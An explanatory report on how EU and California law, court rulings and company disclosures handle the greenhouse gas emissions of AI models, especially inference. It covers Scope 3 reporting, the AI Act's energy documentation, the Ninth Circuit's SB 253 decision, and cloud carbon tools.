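The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish environmental and social information in a common format. The EU narrowed it in 2026 through an amendment, the Omnibus I Directive. According to Llopis-Garcia, companies above both thresholds in the table must still disclose Scope 3 emissions. His hypothetical firm of 200 employees would be far too small for this requirement to apply.

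A covered company reports its gross Scope 3 emissions for each significant category if climate change is a material topic for it. Both conditions require judgement. Category 1 is likely to be significant for most large companies because it includes most of what they buy. But a developer that has released a few small models could judge its Category 11 emissions insignificant and leave them out, and outsiders would lack the usage figures to challenge that decision.

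Under revised standards that apply from the 2027 financial year, companies that buy cloud or data-centre services are asked to show the resulting emissions on a separate line within Category 1. The first reports with that line should appear in 2028. The line is the closest European law comes to requiring a public figure for customers' inference, but it also covers storage, databases and websites. If a bank reported 2,000 tonnes one year and 2,600 the next, the increase could come from AI, from databases it had moved out of its own building, or from a new emission factor.

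Some purchases of AI may not belong on the line. A bank that pays a provider for each token is clearly buying data-centre computing. But if the bank's office software gains an AI assistant, the bank has bought software, and it might reasonably keep the subscription elsewhere in Category 1.

Companies also have to choose their own method. Llopis-Garcia found no standard that tells them which factors to apply to an AI bill. If two banks had the same bill as FinCo, the financial company in the earlier example, one could report 13.4 tonnes and the other 0.5 tonnes.

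### The AI Act's energy documentation

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must make the documentation available to national authorities and to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. This provision gives customers no right to see it.

The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many of the small models that people run on their own machines therefore need no energy documentation.

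For the models that do need it, the Act doesn't specify whether "energy consumption" includes inference. Llopis-Garcia thinks the entry is mainly about training and development. The entry is under a heading about the development process, right after the one on training time and computation. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may also derive it from the computing resources it used, which works for a finished training run but not for future inference.

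The argument for including inference is that the text refers to the energy consumption "of the model" without limiting it to training. Another annex, which lists criteria for systemic risk, mentions training explicitly, so lawmakers could have done the same here.

The position of the entry makes the narrower reading more likely. The Commission has the power to specify how providers measure the figure, which could resolve the question. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part.

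Including inference would also require choosing a unit, such as energy per token or energy per year. A provider could supply either for a model it hosts, but only a benchmark result for weights that others download. Under either reading, the provider would report the number to officials, so it would not help a bank prepare its Category 1 estimate.

### California's emissions law

California's 2023 Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) applies to both private and listed companies, about 2,500 in total according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Their disclosures must include emissions from outside the state.

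The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, were due on 10 November 2026. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), had originally set an August deadline. Its detailed regulation took effect on 12 October, only four weeks before the reports were due, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

For the first year of reporting, CARB's official guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), lets companies submit data they already had or were already collecting in December 2024, when CARB announced this leniency. They may submit an existing annual report and don't need an outside auditor to check the figures. A company that was neither collecting data then nor planning to can send a letter saying so instead of data.

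Companies can also choose their own emission factors for electricity. CARB encourages them to explain their methods and organisational boundaries, but doesn't require it this year. Without that explanation, a reader might not be able to tell whether a developer has counted a rented data centre in Scope 2 or left it for Scope 3.

Under California's SB 253, companies are due to start reporting Scope 3 emissions in 2027. At a workshop in March 2026, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) proposed who would have to report and how they might calculate the emissions, according to Vinson & Elkins' *CARB Previews Proposed Regulations for Scope 3 Emissions Reporting*. By July, CARB was proposing to phase in the requirement, according to ISS-Corporate's *California SB 253 Update*.

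The planned penalties were mild too. Terrascope's *SB 253 Compliance Roadmap* lists a maximum fine of $500,000 per reporting year, but between 2027 and 2030 a company could be penalized over Scope 3 only if it failed to file. Auditors would start checking Scope 3 figures in 2030. A developer could therefore have complied at first with a rough estimate of how much other people use its models.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

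On 9 November 2026, the day before the first deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but found its Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak.

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech, which a state can regulate fairly freely. It reasoned that these reports contain facts about a company's own operations and "function like product warnings in capital markets". The judges also accepted studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8%.

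Scope 3, by contrast, concerns "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". The court held that this was too far removed from a company's own operations to count as commercial speech, so it applied a much stricter test. California had to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the rule failed. Other companies hold the data, so a reporting company must either collect it from them or rely on industry averages and other proxies. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify mandatory reporting when the state could encourage voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. It also found the link between Scope 3 reporting and investors' decisions too weak, and California had offered no relevant evidence that such reporting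 reduces emissions.

The court's point about accuracy is strong for AI, because the estimates for FinCo's bill differ so widely. Its alternatives look weaker. A state agency estimating a closed model's emissions would lack the same token counts and power readings as any other outsider, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not voluntarily reported any emissions figures by August 2026.

The ruling is preliminary. It decides which claims are likely to succeed, and both sides can still argue their case in the lower court, so Marketplace goes too far in saying that the court found the Scope 3 reports "illegal". The lower court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be invalidated too. WilmerHale expected a request for a rehearing by a larger panel, and the case could go to the Supreme Court. Morrison Foerster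 expects the Scope 3 requirement to stay paused "for the foreseeable future".

The same ruling blocked SB 261, another California law, which would require companies to report their climate-related financial risk. Those reports would not have included a figure for inference.

Losing Scope 3 matters more for AI developers than for many other companies because AI developers often rent their servers. In an invented example, a developer uses 50,000 MWh a year in buildings it controls and 1 million MWh on servers that cloud companies control, all on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh. Its Scope 2 emissions are 20,000 tonnes, and its Scope 3 emissions from the rented servers are 400,000 tonnes. Under what remains of SB 253, the developer would report less than 5% of the total. The cloud companies would report the rest in their own Scope 2, but combined with emissions from the electricity they use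 for every other customer.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no greenhouse gas emissions figures, net-zero pledges or sustainability reports, according to Raimonde and Maxwell's *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. Both companies were preparing for the Californian deadline. According to Fortune's reprint of the article (2026), Anthropic was working with Watershed, the firm that led the white paper by Bistline and colleagues, to measure its company-wide footprint. OpenAI was coordinating with its data centre partners.

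It isn't clear whether either company has since filed. Marketplace described the deadline six days after it passed and named no AI company that had met it. Any report they filed had to cover only Scopes 1 and 2, and a company with no data in December 2024 could have sent a letter instead.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November did little to fill the gap. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, reported that the company was relying on gas to power its coming data centres but had said little about the effect on the climate. Who owns and controls the gas plants will affect what Anthropic has to report in California. Emissions from turbines it controls would be in Scope 1, while those from a cloud company's turbines would be in Anthropic's Scope 3, which the ruling has removed from the law for now.

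In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026) cite an estimate by Leitmotiv, a European research group, that OpenAI could cause an additional 115.78 million tonnes of emissions between 2026 and 2030. They note that this is more than Norway and Ireland together emit in a year, but the estimate covers five years and averages about 23 million tonnes a year. It also depends on a forecast of OpenAI's growth, which is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

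Nowak and van Veen filed a complaint about OpenAI's emissions with the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, a system of independent experts, so they are not neutral. 凤凰网's *OpenAI被指排放将超挪威爱尔兰，两机构向联合国投诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the legal charity ClientEarth and Leitmotiv want the experts to state what OpenAI must do to cut emissions, assess the risks to human rights and publish its data. After ClientEarth filed a similar complaint about the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2023, UN experts issued a warning that later featured in a climate lawsuit against the Dutch bank ING. The new complaint could add to the pressure on OpenAI in the same way, even without a binding order.

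Mistral AI has been more open about its Large 2 model, for which it has a life-cycle assessment that includes the figure for a 400-token answer. But a model assessment has a different boundary from a company's inventory, and it doesn't show what Mistral AI would report under Category 11 for the weights it releases.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The large technology companies publish full emissions inventories. Cruz (2026) collected their latest totals for Scopes 1, 2 and 3 combined in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*. Cruz writes for a consultancy that sells advice on energy-efficient AI, but the companies reported the totals themselves.

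| Company | Period | Total emissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 80.9 million t | +58% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 20.3 million t | +58% since the year to June 2020 |
| Google | 2025 | 14.5 million t | +81% since 2019 |
| Meta | 2024 | 8.2 million t | +60% since 2020 |

The totals aren't quite comparable. Google's comes from an "ambition-based" measure, introduced in 2025, that leaves out nearly a quarter of the 18.8 million tonnes counted under the GHG Protocol's rules. Microsoft's total follows what it calls "management's criteria", and its emissions rose by 62% in the series that follows the GHG Protocol. Amazon's total is the largest partly because the company also delivers parcels.

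All four companies name data centres or AI as a cause of the increase, but the totals can't show how much of it AI caused. Microsoft attributes the 25% rise in its emissions in its latest year mainly to building data centres and to pausing its purchases of certain renewable energy certificates. Pausing those purchases raises market-based emissions even if the servers use no more electricity.

The choice of headline figure also affects what readers notice. Amazon leads with emissions per dollar of sales, which fell by 38% between 2019 and 2025 by Cruz's calculation. Its total emissions rose by 58% over the same period because sales grew about two and a half times. The text of Microsoft's latest report gives the one-year rise in emissions, but readers have to calculate the change since 2020 from a separate data sheet.

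These disclosures don't report inference separately. Eric Masanet, who studies the energy use of data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that there is "no line item for AI in most or any" of the industry's sustainability reports. When a customer uses a model in Google's or Microsoft's own data centres, the provider includes the emissions from that electricity in its Scope 2 total, along with those from training, storage and everything else its servers do. Outsiders often can't tell which servers are running AI rather than doing other work, such as streaming films.

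Category 11 doesn't help much either. It includes the electricity that devices use after they are sold, and all four companies sell devices, such as Microsoft's games consoles and Meta's headsets. These emissions appear to be a small part of the total, since Mooldijk and Fraser attribute about half of large technology companies' emissions to data centre electricity and the other half to the supply chain, mostly chipmaking.

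If a company counted emissions from the use of downloaded weights, they would be in Category 11 too, but readers couldn't tell from its total. Meta is the most interesting case because so many people have downloaded its Llama models. Nobody can tell whether its 8.2 million tonnes include the electricity those people use, and the total is for 2024, so it doesn't cover the growth in use since then. SAP already reports Category 11 emissions for software that customers run on their own servers, so a company can make this kind of entry without metering its customers, although SAP knows who its customers are and Meta mostly doesn't know who runs Llama.

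### What cloud customers can see

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure each offer customers a tool that estimates the emissions from their cloud use. All three tools now include the cloud company's Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. Llopis-Garcia compared the tools' level of detail as of October 2026 and found that none showed AI use by model.

| Tool | Level of detail | Where AI use appears |
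|---|---|---|
| AWS Sustainability | Three services (computing, storage and content delivery), with the rest under "Other" | Rented servers under computing; hosted models under "Other" |
| Google Cloud Carbon Footprint | Individual products | Separate lines for Vertex AI, a platform for building and running models, and the Gemini API |
| Azure Carbon Optimization | Individual resources, such as one server or database | In the resource that the customer uses, with no split by model |
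| Azure Emissions Impact Dashboard, until March 2027 | Whole subscription | In the total |

Google's is the most useful for this purpose. If a customer uses only one model through the Gemini API, the figure for that product is in effect a figure for that model. Dividing it by the tokens on the bill gives an emission factor. The factor still depends on how Google divides its emissions among customers, and it is no longer specific to one model if the customer uses a second.

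On AWS, a customer that uses hosted models has a harder time isolating inference emissions, because the "Other" category could also include databases and dozens of other services. If a customer rents whole servers to run an open-weight model and rents nothing else, nearly all the emissions listed under computing come from inference.

The many companies that buy AI from the developer can't use these tools. A firm with fifty ChatGPT seats has an account with OpenAI but not with the cloud company that runs the servers. OpenAI could use its own cloud account to get an emissions figure for the rented servers and tell each customer its share, but it isn't required to.

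### Why providers withhold figures

Providers have commercial reasons to keep each model's energy per token secret. The figure would help competitors estimate a model's size and how efficiently its developer runs it, much as outsiders now estimate energy from size and speed. It would also help customers estimate the provider's profit margin, because electricity is one of the costs of serving a token.

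A provider could also reasonably worry that a single number would mislead. Energy per token depends heavily on how busy the servers are, so a company that published an honest average could look worse than a rival that published its best case. This is a good reason to state the conditions alongside the figure, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing, because customers then fall back on factors that may be off by ten times.

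Raimonde and Maxwell offer a simpler explanation for the lack of company-wide totals: many investors have stopped asking for them, and American regulators have retreated. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that opponents of the Californian laws also claimed compliance would impose massive costs on businesses. The claim is more convincing for a manufacturer with thousands of suppliers than for a developer whose emissions come mostly from a few cloud companies, all of which already calculate each customer's share.

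According to Masanet, the industry would prefer accounting that includes the emissions AI might save elsewhere. But he points out that nobody knows whether those savings will be real, or large enough to offset the data centres' emissions. Checking would require the data on electricity use that the companies withhold.

Supporters of disclosure mostly argue that it changes behaviour. Mary Nichols, a former chair of CARB, told Marketplace she hoped published figures would pressure companies to clean up. The 7 to 8% reductions that the Ninth Circuit accepted are some evidence that this works for Scopes 1 and 2. They are weaker evidence for per-model figures, which would instead work by letting customers choose a model that uses less energy.

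In 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an initiative to ask large AI companies to publish their full environmental impact, according to 凤凰网. Ioannis Ioannou of the London Business School told Raimonde and Maxwell that the companies "should absolutely be disclosing", given the potential scale of their impact.

Providers could give customers much of what they need without publishing a figure for every model. A provider could send each customer an annual total for the emissions from its own use, calculated from the actual servers and grids. The customer could divide that total by its tokens to get emissions per token, but couldn't calculate the energy per token without also knowing the electricity's carbon intensity. This would protect the provider's energy data fairly well, but the customer couldn't tell whether a low figure came from an efficient model or a clean grid.
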